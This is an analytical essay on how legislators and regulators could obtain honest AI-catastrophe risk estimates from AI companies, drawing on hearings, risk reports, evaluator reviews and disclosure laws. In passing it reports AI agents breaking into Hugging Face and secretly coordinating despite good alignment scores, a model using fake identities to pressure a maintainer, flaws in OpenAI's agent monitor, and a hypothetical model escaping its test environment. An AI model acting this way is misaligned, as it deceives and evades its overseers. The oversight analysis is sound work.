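Coxon estimated the chance of humanity losing control of AI. He said this "could end in human extinction", but did not say how likely extinction was. Turner's figure appears in Stan's report and in Gioino's *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (2026). Both present it as his view without making clear whether he gave it during the hearing. These reports give no deadline for either estimate. The two men may also have meant different events, since people could lose control of AI gradually without anything they would call a takeover.

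Some of the most useful testimony from the former employees was about events that had already happened. Coxon said AI now wrote most of the code at these companies and that people no longer checked it very carefully. Near the end of his time at Anthropic, he had been trying to "automate" his own work. An investigator could test these claims by looking at records of who reviewed each code change and how long they spent on it.

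Turner described his attempt to change Google's agreement with the Pentagon. He had sent Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures. Hassabis passed the proposals to two senior policy executives, but according to Turner, Google signed while the executives were still reviewing them. These exchanges should have left emails and dated drafts. The episode shows how the company handled one objection to military use, but it is only indirect evidence of how likely anyone at Google thought an AI takeover was.

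Kokotajlo cited a test at OpenAI in which agents reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. He said the agents had "reasonable-looking scores" on tests of alignment, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They still coordinated in secret, and OpenAI took days to find out. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024 and was relying on what the company had disclosed, so a current employee who investigated the incident would have been a better witness to the details. But if his account is correct, good test scores are weaker evidence of safety than a developer might hope.

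Jumaane Williams, New York City's elected Public Advocate, instead asked the companies to name the safeguard they would resist most (New York City Public Advocate, *NYC Public Advocate Questions A.I. Industry Leaders About Dangers and Safeguards*, 2026). A company's answer might reveal something about its priorities, but it would be hard to convert into a belief about risk. The company could oppose a rule because it considers the danger small, or because it considers the rule expensive or badly designed.

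### SpaceXAI's turn

SpaceXAI did not attend the 5 October hearing despite its subpoena, and Menin planned to go to court. The company then sent Gabriela Castillo Madrid, its senior manager of global government affairs, to a second hearing on 16 October. BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* quotes Menin's complaint that the company appeared only after a subpoena and the threat of further legal action.

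Devin Kim, a former employee, alleged that SpaceXAI had fired him after he raised safety concerns about its chatbot, Grok. He testified that only three of the company's 200 technical employees had worked on safety training while he was there. That count depends on what he meant by safety training, and staff lists and job descriptions could confirm or correct it.

Castillo Madrid testified under oath that she did not know about Kim's dismissal or his allegations. She may well have been telling the truth, because someone in government affairs would not necessarily hear about an engineer's departure. But the Council still could not learn the company's side of the dispute from the witness the company had sent.

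Menin got clearer evidence from the product by showing that Grok could produce a sexualised image of her within seconds. Castillo Madrid replied that the safety team could look into the incident, but did not directly address the images. As with the two ignition switches in the GM case, a simple test established what the company's witness could not or would not confirm. A city council can't test for loss of control this way, so it must rely much more on what the company knows.

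### Why did nobody give a number?

The choice of witnesses explains part of it. Three of the four company representatives on 5 October worked on policy and may never have seen the most sensitive test results. They would also have taken a large personal risk by announcing a figure their chief executive had not approved. This fits Graham less well, because his team studies dangerous capabilities. He could also have mentioned that Amodei, his own chief executive, had publicly put the chance of things going really badly at 25 per cent in September 2025. Graham may not have agreed with that estimate, but mentioning it would have given the Council something to ask about.

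It is also quite possible that the companies had no agreed number. Employees can disagree by a factor of a hundred, and a figure for all of AI would depend on what competitors and governments do. In a safety framework published in 2025, Meta wrote that the science of evaluating models was not robust enough to provide definitive quantitative measures of risk. Cahill's reply is consistent with that, although "not in front of me" suggests he had a more precise document in mind.

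Menin's wording was ambiguous. "Quantify the risk" in a worst case could mean giving the probability that it happens or the number of people it would kill. She did not specify a period or say whether she meant one company's models or the whole industry's. An honest expert could reasonably have asked what she meant, but a witness could still have chosen a definition and given a rough range, as Amodei had done on a podcast.

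Dwyer argued that the number is irrelevant, and he was partly right. Suppose the public would accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that a new model causes a catastrophe. A 1 per cent risk and a 20 per cent risk would then both be unacceptable, and nobody would need to settle which figure was correct before deciding not to train the model.

But OpenAI would still need to know whether the risk was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, because the first would be too high and the second would not. An "extremely strong case" that people can control a model is a claim that the chance of losing control is very low, and someone has to judge how low, even if they express it in words. Dwyer's position also leaves open what happens when a competitor trains a dangerous model anyway. Whether the risk is 1 or 20 per cent could then greatly affect how urgently a government should act.

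Dwyer did give the Council a standard it can use. If OpenAI believes nobody should train a model without an extremely strong safety case, it should have one for each model it trains. Investigators could ask for the document, the date it was finished and the names of anyone who disagreed. OpenAI could provide all of these without estimating the odds of a catastrophe.

Evasion remains a plausible explanation, because any number would have been awkward. A witness would have had to explain why the company was still building the technology if the answer was 10 per cent, or why its chief executive had signed a statement about extinction if it was 1 in a million. Giving no number was therefore the safest answer whatever the witness believed, so the silence is hard to interpret.

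A witness's refusal to give a number reveals little about whether the company has a private estimate. Suppose a company is equally likely to have an estimate or not, and its witness declines to give a number 95 per cent of the time if it has none and 90 per cent of the time if it has one. Hearing the witness decline would lower the chance that the company has an estimate from 50 per cent to about 49 per cent. These figures are invented, but the result would be similar whenever honest and evasive witnesses tend to give the same answer. Judson Lovingood, the NASA manager who wrote "Cannot quantify", disclosed a figure only because Feynman kept asking.

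The former employees' estimates have a different problem, which is that people who resign over safety are likely to be more worried than the colleagues who stay. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 employees think that losing control is more likely than not. If 10 of those 50 resign over safety, along with 5 of the other 950, two-thirds of those who resigned will hold a view that only 5 per cent of the original staff held. A council that invites prominent whistleblowers selects for more worried people again.

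The staff who remain are not a neutral sample either. People who consider the work too dangerous may never join, many employees own shares in the company, and the company picks who speaks for it. A large survey by Katja Grace and colleagues gives some idea of opinion outside this group, though it dates from 2023. The median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. Coxon and Turner seem to put it much higher, but even the median is far from negligible.

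Coxon and Turner had also worked at these companies in 2026, so they may know something the surveyed researchers did not. Their estimates would be more persuasive if current staff with access to the same information gave similar ones in private. Of the companies' answers, Cahill's is the easiest to follow up. The Council can ask Meta whether the framework he mentioned exists and, if so, request a copy.

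## What internal risk estimates do AI companies hold, and who can already see them?

Meta's witness in New York mentioned a risk framework that he did not have in front of him. Frontier developers have a lot of written material about the dangers of their models. They publish some of it, share more with outside evaluators and regulators, and keep the rest private.

Anthropic is the best test case because it regularly publishes risk reports and in 2026 let outsiders compare one with its internal data. It may well be more open than its competitors, so we can't assume they withhold as little as it does.

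### What the companies write down

Most large developers have set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company has promised to add safeguards or examine the danger more closely. A model might cross one if it could help someone with basic scientific training build a biological weapon. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a "High" and a "Critical" level for the main dangers it tracks. Thresholds help an investigator because the company has to decide whether a new model crosses them, and it usually records its reasons.

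These decisions depend heavily on test results. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave scores on 212 benchmarks to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR also received answers to a questionnaire, interviewed a member of Anthropic's "AI R&D Intel" team, and had 10 business days to run a few tests of its own (METR, 2026). A committee that wanted to know how much Anthropic thought AI was speeding up its research could start by asking for that team's files.

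Companies also review incidents in which a model misbehaved. Anthropic, for instance, published an account of a British government test in which Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer. Outsiders conduct some reviews too. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR has not checked the fixes. Such reviews are good evidence of what happened but only indirect evidence of how likely anyone thought a catastrophe was.

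Developers also forecast their own progress, because they have to decide years ahead how many chips to buy. A forecast that next year's model will do most of a researcher's job shows what the company expects to have to control, although it isn't an estimate of harm.

### Anthropic's August 2026 report

A risk report combines this evidence into an overall judgement. Anthropic published its second, covering February to July, on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report assesses four threats. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one covering known weapons and the other new ones. The third is misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with access to important systems pursues aims its developer did not intend. The fourth is automated research and development (R&D), in which AI speeds up the creation of more powerful AI.

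Anthropic gave its conclusions in words. A security blogger's commentary, also called *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes how they had changed since February. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also judged the risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be higher, after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. It kept its rating for automated R&D at "low" but was less sure of it, because its models had reached the top of its best tests, which could no longer measure improvement.

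The report also stated that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic thought AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

Anthropic disclosed most of this voluntarily. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely and often criticises it, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had revealed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. He was grateful for the detail, provided the company was not silently leaving out the worst.

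The evidence behind the ratings is harder to judge. METR (2026) reviewed the automated R&D section of the previous report, from February, and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was its survey of Anthropic's staff about how much the models helped them. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and its own earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys poorly. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the section also relied on internal test suites and on monitoring for signs of acceleration, neither of which the public could see.

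A rating of "low" is also imprecise. A 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe over ten years, spread evenly, comes to about 0.5 per cent for each six-month reporting period. Many people would call a 0.5 per cent risk low, but many would call it outrageous if the risk was human extinction.

### Personal estimates

People who work at these companies have given much larger numbers in public. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Amodei's estimate of 25 per cent was for things going really badly. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of what is now Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

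These are personal judgements, and each man was answering a different question. Unlike Amodei, Hubinger gave a deadline. Amodei's "really badly" could include outcomes that people survive. All three were talking about AI in general, including future systems built by other companies.

Anthropic's "low" rating covers only the models it had at the time. Hubinger also considers current models low-risk, so he can accept his employer's rating and still expect later models to be very dangerous. A questioner would be wrong to present the two figures to him as a contradiction.

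Unlike the tobacco executives, AI leaders have themselves published the conclusion that their technology is dangerous, so any hidden information is more likely to be the evidence: how fast the models are improving, what went wrong in tests, and which colleagues disagreed. But a company can more easily admit that AI is dangerous than that its own product is. It could be frank about the industry's risk and still understate the danger of its next release, and an investigator would need internal files to find out.

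### What METR saw inside Anthropic

In 2026 METR gained closer access to Anthropic's internal evidence than any legislature had. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They conducted about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

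METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

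In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that an earlier Anthropic document put the index's acceleration at about 1.7, and that adding newer internal models raised it to 1.9. He writes that with only the released models, one could still argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace.

METR also read a private version of the August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

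Brinsa adds that METR calculated from the private figures that the speed-up was 1.97 by one leading indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it was not false. It left out how close the guess was to two and how unsure the company was, which mattered because two was the figure in Anthropic's safety threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early warning threshold in July, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

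The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

| Material | What METR saw | What the public saw |
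|---|---|---|
| August risk report | A private version | A redacted version |
| Effect of AI on research speed | An estimate just below 2, possibly above it | "Not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Forecasts for a future model | Yes | Redacted |
| Analysis of what might slow progress | Yes | Redacted |
| Split of computing power between safety and capabilities | No, because Anthropic dropped the planned check | Nothing |

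Anthropic's reason is serious. Publishing a training method that doubles the speed of progress could help every competitor move faster, and people worried about a race should not want that. But the same information is worth a great deal of money, so a company would want to protect it even if safety were no concern. Outsiders can't tell from a redacted page which motive counted for more.

The agreement limited what Anthropic could hide. METR could disclose that redactions existed, say whether its findings depended on them, and publish its overall conclusions about risk. It also listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe. Both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted material, so a reader with the full text might not have reached a firmer conclusion.

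METR had less freedom than an investigator with a subpoena. Anthropic withdrew the check on its computing power halfway through, and METR could not require it. METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. One member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Other reviews have had even narrower terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an earlier pilot, which METR published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated in that report that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from exceptions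 it noted.

Mowshowitz supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the rest. The subpoena would be unusually easy to write, because a committee can learn from METR's table which records exist.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the same time. Its safety policy includes a threshold that is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. In an early amendment to its share prospectus, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, it filed another amendment stating that it had met the threshold.

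*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had made the decision "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models. One day earlier, the company had published test results for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, and said it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In September, METR (2026) had also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

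Zinner notes that Anthropic did not contradict itself, because its doubts on 9 November concerned only Mythos 5.2, while the filing also took account of the progress it expected from later models. Anthropic could therefore have honestly answered "no" if a senator had asked that week whether its latest model had crossed the threshold, and "yes" if the senator had asked whether the company had.

The threshold is also hard to apply. METR's factor of two covered all causes of acceleration. If AI accounted for 80 per cent of the extra speed, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, which is below two. Ajeya Cotra, another METR researcher, nevertheless wrote before the 10 November filing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, basing her conclusion on the assessment and the company's policy.

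The dates alone can't prove that METR's assessment or the share sale pushed Anthropic into the disclosure, though the sequence might suggest it. Anthropic may have been reaching the same conclusion from its own forecasts. The public learned the conclusion without seeing those forecasts.

Anthropic had a lot at stake in the accuracy of its prospectus. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, describes a plan for the company and some existing holders to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or roughly $58 billion to $64 billion in total. But a prospectus is also a sales document. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the original October version mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot".

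### Which laws can reach this material?

Anthropic chose to let METR in. Several laws oblige developers to disclose some of the same material, mostly to officials.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who receives the information | Maximum penalty | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | Safety frameworks and reports on new models |
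| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 | The public and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Safety frameworks and the office's annual reports |
| EU AI Act | Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | The European AI Office | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | At most a summary |
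| US securities law | In effect | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | Damages, and prison for wilful falsehoods | The whole filing |
| Federal Trade Commission demands | Sent in October 2026 | The Commission | None until a court orders compliance | Usually nothing unless the Commission brings or settles a case |

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so it covers events far smaller than extinction.

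The most revealing documents go to California's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, a large developer must normally send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state's public records law does not apply to these reports. From 2027, the office will publish an anonymised annual account of incidents.

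SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements, sworn or not, about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, which would protect most sincere opinions. If the state's attorney general objected to a phrase like "not yet by a factor of 2", the company could reply that this was its central estimate and that it thought the estimate was, if anything, too high. The attorney general would also have to show that a statement about research speed was a statement about catastrophic risk. Even if the case succeeded, a $1 million penalty would be small for a company selling tens of billions of dollars of shares.

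Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full text for five years, so an unredacted copy should exist if an investigator obtains a subpoena within that time.

After New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to the California law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The reports will go to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general will be able to sue over missing reports or false statements. None of these provisions was in effect when the New York City Council questioned the companies in October 2026.

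**European Union.** The EU AI Act gives regulators the strongest powers in the group to obtain information. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents and test models, including by accessing their source code. It can fine a company that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For a company with worldwide sales of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion.

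A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a developer must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk and send the AI Office a report on each model. This is the closest current law comes to requiring an internal risk estimate. The estimate can be a percentage or a word such as "moderate".

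The Act protects business secrets, so outsiders can't read the reports. Signatories must publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. METR provides technical assistance to the AI Office, though its agreements with companies presumably prevent it from sharing what they showed it in confidence.

Securities law requires a company selling shares to describe the main risks to the investment. If the prospectus contains a materially false statement or misleading omission, investors can sue, and the company can't avoid liability by proving it was careful. The law on insincere opinions applies too. Wilful falsehoods can be punished by up to five years in prison.

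This is the only duty in the table that produces a document anyone can read in full, and it revealed Anthropic's decision on the threshold. Because the duty protects the value of the investment, a company might not have to disclose a danger that would hurt strangers without affecting the share price. A company that stays private has no prospectus to publish, though it is still barred from lying to its investors.

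**Federal Trade Commission.** The FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The agency also planned to make top executives testify under oath. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News but would not comment further. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*.

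Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the investigation came amid scrutiny of previously secret AI security incidents. The FTC's authority comes from consumer protection law, so its lawyers will probably compare what the companies promised customers with what their own tests and incident reviews showed. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive. An internal estimate of the chance of extinction would be relevant only if it bore on something the company had told consumers or on harm to them.

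Curi's source said the FTC would later send demands to third-party AI organisations. If these include evaluators, it might get copies of evidence that the companies redacted, much as Congress seems to have received the GM engineer's form from a supplier. The law keeps material obtained this way confidential, but the FTC can't use that protection to refuse a request from a congressional committee. It only has to notify the company that supplied the documents.

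## How could questioning be designed to draw out an honest estimate?

The FTC's lawyers can ask OpenAI and Anthropic for documents, written answers and testimony in any order. Congressional committees may soon have the same choice. Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Democrats take over the majority in January 2027. They could then issue subpoenas, which House Democrats had no power to do when they wrote to AI companies in August. House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends, so an inquiry that opened in January would have two years.

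The New York City Council questioned the companies in public without first getting their internal files. An inquiry looking for an honest risk estimate should probably hold its public hearing last.

### Files first, the hearing last

Investigators should begin by telling the company to stop deleting messages, then demand documents. They can ask for test reports, incident reviews, forecasts, decisions on capability thresholds, and drafts of risk reports with colleagues' comments. They should ask for a list of everything the company withholds, because the title of a withheld memo can reveal that an estimate exists. They should also send a similar request to outside evaluators, who may hold copies.

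Next, the investigators should depose the people who ran the tests and wrote the memos. They should choose these witnesses from the names on the documents, because a company that picks its own witnesses may send someone from its policy team. A tester can explain what "moderate" meant in a memo, say who read it, and describe decisions that nobody wrote down.

Written questions to the company, answered under oath, work better after the depositions. By then investigators will have learned the company's terms and can use them in the questions. The company also has time to look things up, which makes "I don't have that in front of me" a poor answer. Its lawyers will draft the replies carefully, but the testers will already have given their own accounts.

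At the public hearing, members can then ask the chief executive to confirm or dispute particular facts. This also limits political display. Members will still make speeches, but the inquiry no longer depends on what they can find out in five minutes. Committee staff could question the chief executive for an hour before members do, and the committee could publish the full deposition transcripts so that viewers can check dramatic clips against them.

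One reason to hold a hearing earlier is that a public denial may provoke other insiders to come forward. The 1994 tobacco hearing led to testimony from two of Philip Morris's scientists within two weeks. But an executive who has denied a danger on television has a reason to keep denying it. I'd use an early hearing only if the document demands had stalled.

### Making one witness answer for the company

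In New York, SpaceXAI's witness said she did not know about an engineer's dismissal, and the Council could not make her find out. In a federal lawsuit, a company can choose a witness to speak for it, called a corporate designee, who must learn the answers to such questions. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 30(b)(6), the other side lists the subjects it will ask about in reasonable detail, and the two sides must discuss the list. The company may then divide the subjects among several designees, who prepare by reading files and talking to colleagues.

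The rule can cover opinions as well as facts. In *United States v. Taylor* (1996), a federal court in North Carolina wrote that a designee must testify about the company's "subjective beliefs and opinions". A lawyer could therefore list "the company's assessment of the chance of losing control of this model" as a subject. If staff disagreed, the designee should be able to describe the disagreement. The company may still answer that it never formed a view. Many courts also let a company later contradict its designee's testimony if it can explain why.

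The FTC has a similar rule for its own investigations. Congress appears to have no such rule, although a committee can ask a company to prepare a witness in this way and complain publicly if the company refuses.

Executive certification would make a named person responsible for a risk report before any investigation began. It would be modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. The Act requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' periodic financial reports. Under *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, those who knowingly certify a report that doesn't meet the law's requirements can go to prison for up to 10 years, or 20 if they do so wilfully. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) argues that AI developers also report on their own safety without outside checks or personal liability.

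An AI executive should certify facts rather than a belief. Prosecutors would have the same trouble with "I believe the risk is low" that they had with "I believe nicotine is not addictive." The executive could more usefully swear to having read every estimate on an attached list, had staff search for others, and disclosed every written objection from the testing team.

Enforcement of the financial version has been weak. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Unflexed Muscle* (2025) found that fewer than two dozen enforcement actions between 2020 and 2024 accused chief executives or finance chiefs of false certification, mostly at small companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2023 financial year alone. In an early criminal case, a jury acquitted HealthSouth founder Richard Scrushy despite what The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick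 Proves Harder Than Expected* called "a wealth of evidence". Certification may still make executives ask their staff more questions, which these figures don't measure.

An early version of California's AI bill SB 1047 would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify compliance each year under penalty of perjury. Critics said developers could go to jail for mistakes, but Brookings disputed this. The bill's backers dropped the perjury penalty in August 2024, according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, and the governor vetoed the bill the following month.

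| Step | Congressional committee | Lawsuit or federal agency | Would a new law help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get existing records | Can compel | Can compel | Not essential |
| Depose technical staff | Can compel if its rules allow depositions | Can compel | Not essential |
| Get sworn written answers | Can ask; power to compel is less clear | Can compel | Yes, for Congress |
| Question a corporate designee | Can ask | Can compel in federal lawsuits and FTC investigations | Yes, for Congress |
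| Have executives certify a risk report | Can ask | A settlement could require it | Yes |
| Poll staff in confidence | Can commission one | Rarely practical | Yes, to make the company cooperate |

If a company refuses to swear to its written answers, committee staff can read them to a witness at a deposition and ask whether each one is true.

A law that forced companies to publish opinions about risk might fail in court. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court considered a California law that made large social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and similar content. The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies express views on contested subjects. A few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had stopped California from making online businesses assess in writing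 whether their services might expose children to harmful content.

A developer could argue that its estimate of the odds of human extinction is also an opinion on a contested subject. The state could reply that losing control of a model is a hazard of the product and has little to do with anyone's views on speech. I think the state has the better argument when it asks about a defined hazard in a particular model, and a weaker one when it asks about the future of AI in general. A subpoena for an estimate that staff have already written down is much safer legally, because the company does not have to form or publish a new opinion.

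### Questions for an imagined company

Suppose a developer called Larkfield wants its newest model to run most of the company's research without a person approving each step. In its risk report, Larkfield describes the chance of losing control as "low". A committee demands documents, and Larkfield's list of withheld papers includes a memo called "Loss-of-control estimates, third draft". At a deposition, a tester says that three colleagues each estimated the chance that, within a year, the model would evade monitoring and cause at least $1 billion in damage. They wrote 0.5, 2 and 8 per cent.

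If a senator now asked Larkfield's chief executive for the chance of a catastrophe, "I don't know" would still be a safe reply. Narrower questions make it harder to avoid the subject:

| Written question | Likely evasive answer | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Which estimates of the chance of losing control of this model did staff write between January and June? | "We have no single agreed figure." | The list of withheld papers; earlier drafts of the risk report |
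| Who made each estimate, and who received it? | "It was a collaborative process." | Edit histories, access logs and meeting invitations |
| What event and period did each one cover? | "The figures were only illustrative." | The instructions to the people who made the estimates |
| Who objected to the rating "low", and what did they propose instead? | "We encourage healthy debate." | Comments on drafts; messages to the testing manager |
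| What test result would have raised the rating or stopped the launch? | "We consider all the evidence." | The test plan, if someone dated it before the results came in |

The period a question covers matters because a risk of 2 per cent a year, if it stays constant, comes to about 9.6 per cent over five years (1 − 0.98⁵). An executive who swears to "about 2 per cent" and a researcher who swears to "nearly 10" may hold the same belief if the executive means one year and the researcher means five.

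The honest answer to the last question may be that nobody at Larkfield had decided what would stop the launch. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. But if a dated test plan specified that one escape from the test environment would raise the rating, and the model escaped twice, the committee can ask why the rating stayed the same.

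At the hearing, a member could ask the chief executive, "Did you see the 8 per cent estimate before you approved the launch on 9 June?" If the answer is no, an access log can help the committee check it. The chief executive might also say that the estimate was wrong and explain why. That could be an honest answer, and the committee could ask the person who made the estimate to respond.

Narrow questions about precautions can be even easier to check. The Future of Life Institute's *Internal Deployments* (2025) asked AI companies in a questionnaire whether they log all inputs and outputs of models used internally and keep the logs for at least 30 days. An investigator could test a sworn "yes" by asking for a log from four weeks earlier.

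Critics might object that a percentage gives a guess false precision. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that inside a lab, 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine learning researchers supports the objection. According to Fortune (2026), the typical respondent put a 5 per cent chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, but 10 per cent when the question specified people losing control of AI. The second outcome is included in the first, so it can't be more likely. Differences of that size in one person's answers therefore mean little.

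Investigators can ask for a range instead. They can also ask whether the chance is above 1 in 1,000, then above 1 in 100. A witness who honestly can't choose between 5 and 10 per cent can still answer "yes" to both. At Larkfield, the gap between the testers' estimates of 0.5 and 8 per cent is more informative than the average, because it shows that they disagreed by a factor of 16 about the same event.

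Larkfield might say that the withheld memo contains trade secrets or details that would help someone misuse the model. Both concerns can be valid, but they apply mainly to methods. The committee could publish the three estimates, the definition of the event and the objections without revealing how to train the model or get around its safeguards. It could hear the rest in a closed session, or let staff with technical training read the memo at Larkfield's office without taking a copy.

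Companies have some reason to fear leaks, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from being sued over what they disclose in official proceedings. A court can better protect a document by ordering limits on who may read it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would use licensed verifiers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that companies could redact trade secrets and security details from published reports, but the verifiers of the largest developers would see everything.

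### Asking the staff in confidence

Feynman got the shuttle engineers' estimates by having each of them write down a number. A committee could do something similar with several hundred employees of a frontier developer. It could subpoena the staff list, draw a random sample from each technical team, and hire an outside statistician to run the poll. Everyone would estimate the probability of the same defined event over the same period by choosing a range, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100".

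The committee should publish the spread of answers. If nine people say 0.1 per cent and one says 50, the average is about 5 per cent, which none of them believes.

Self-selection could ruin the poll. Suppose the statistician contacts 400 people, 120 reply, and 36 of those put the risk above 10 per cent. That is 30 per cent of the replies, but the share of all 400 could be anywhere from 9 per cent, if none of the other 280 would agree, to 79 per cent, if all of them would. With 360 replies and the same 30 per cent, the range narrows to between 27 and 37 per cent, so a high response rate matters more than a large sample.

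People are more likely to reply if nobody can trace their answers. Small teams are a problem, because an answer from "a woman on the four-person biosecurity team" is not anonymous. The statistician could combine small teams, or use a version of a method that Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. Each person tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever they think, and those who get tails answer truthfully. If 65 per cent say "yes" to "Is the risk above 10 per cent?", the true share p satisfies:

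0.5 + 0.5p = 0.65, so p = 0.30

Nobody can tell whether an individual "yes" came from the coin, but the estimate is less precise. With 360 replies, its margin of error is about 10 percentage points, compared with 5 for a direct question.

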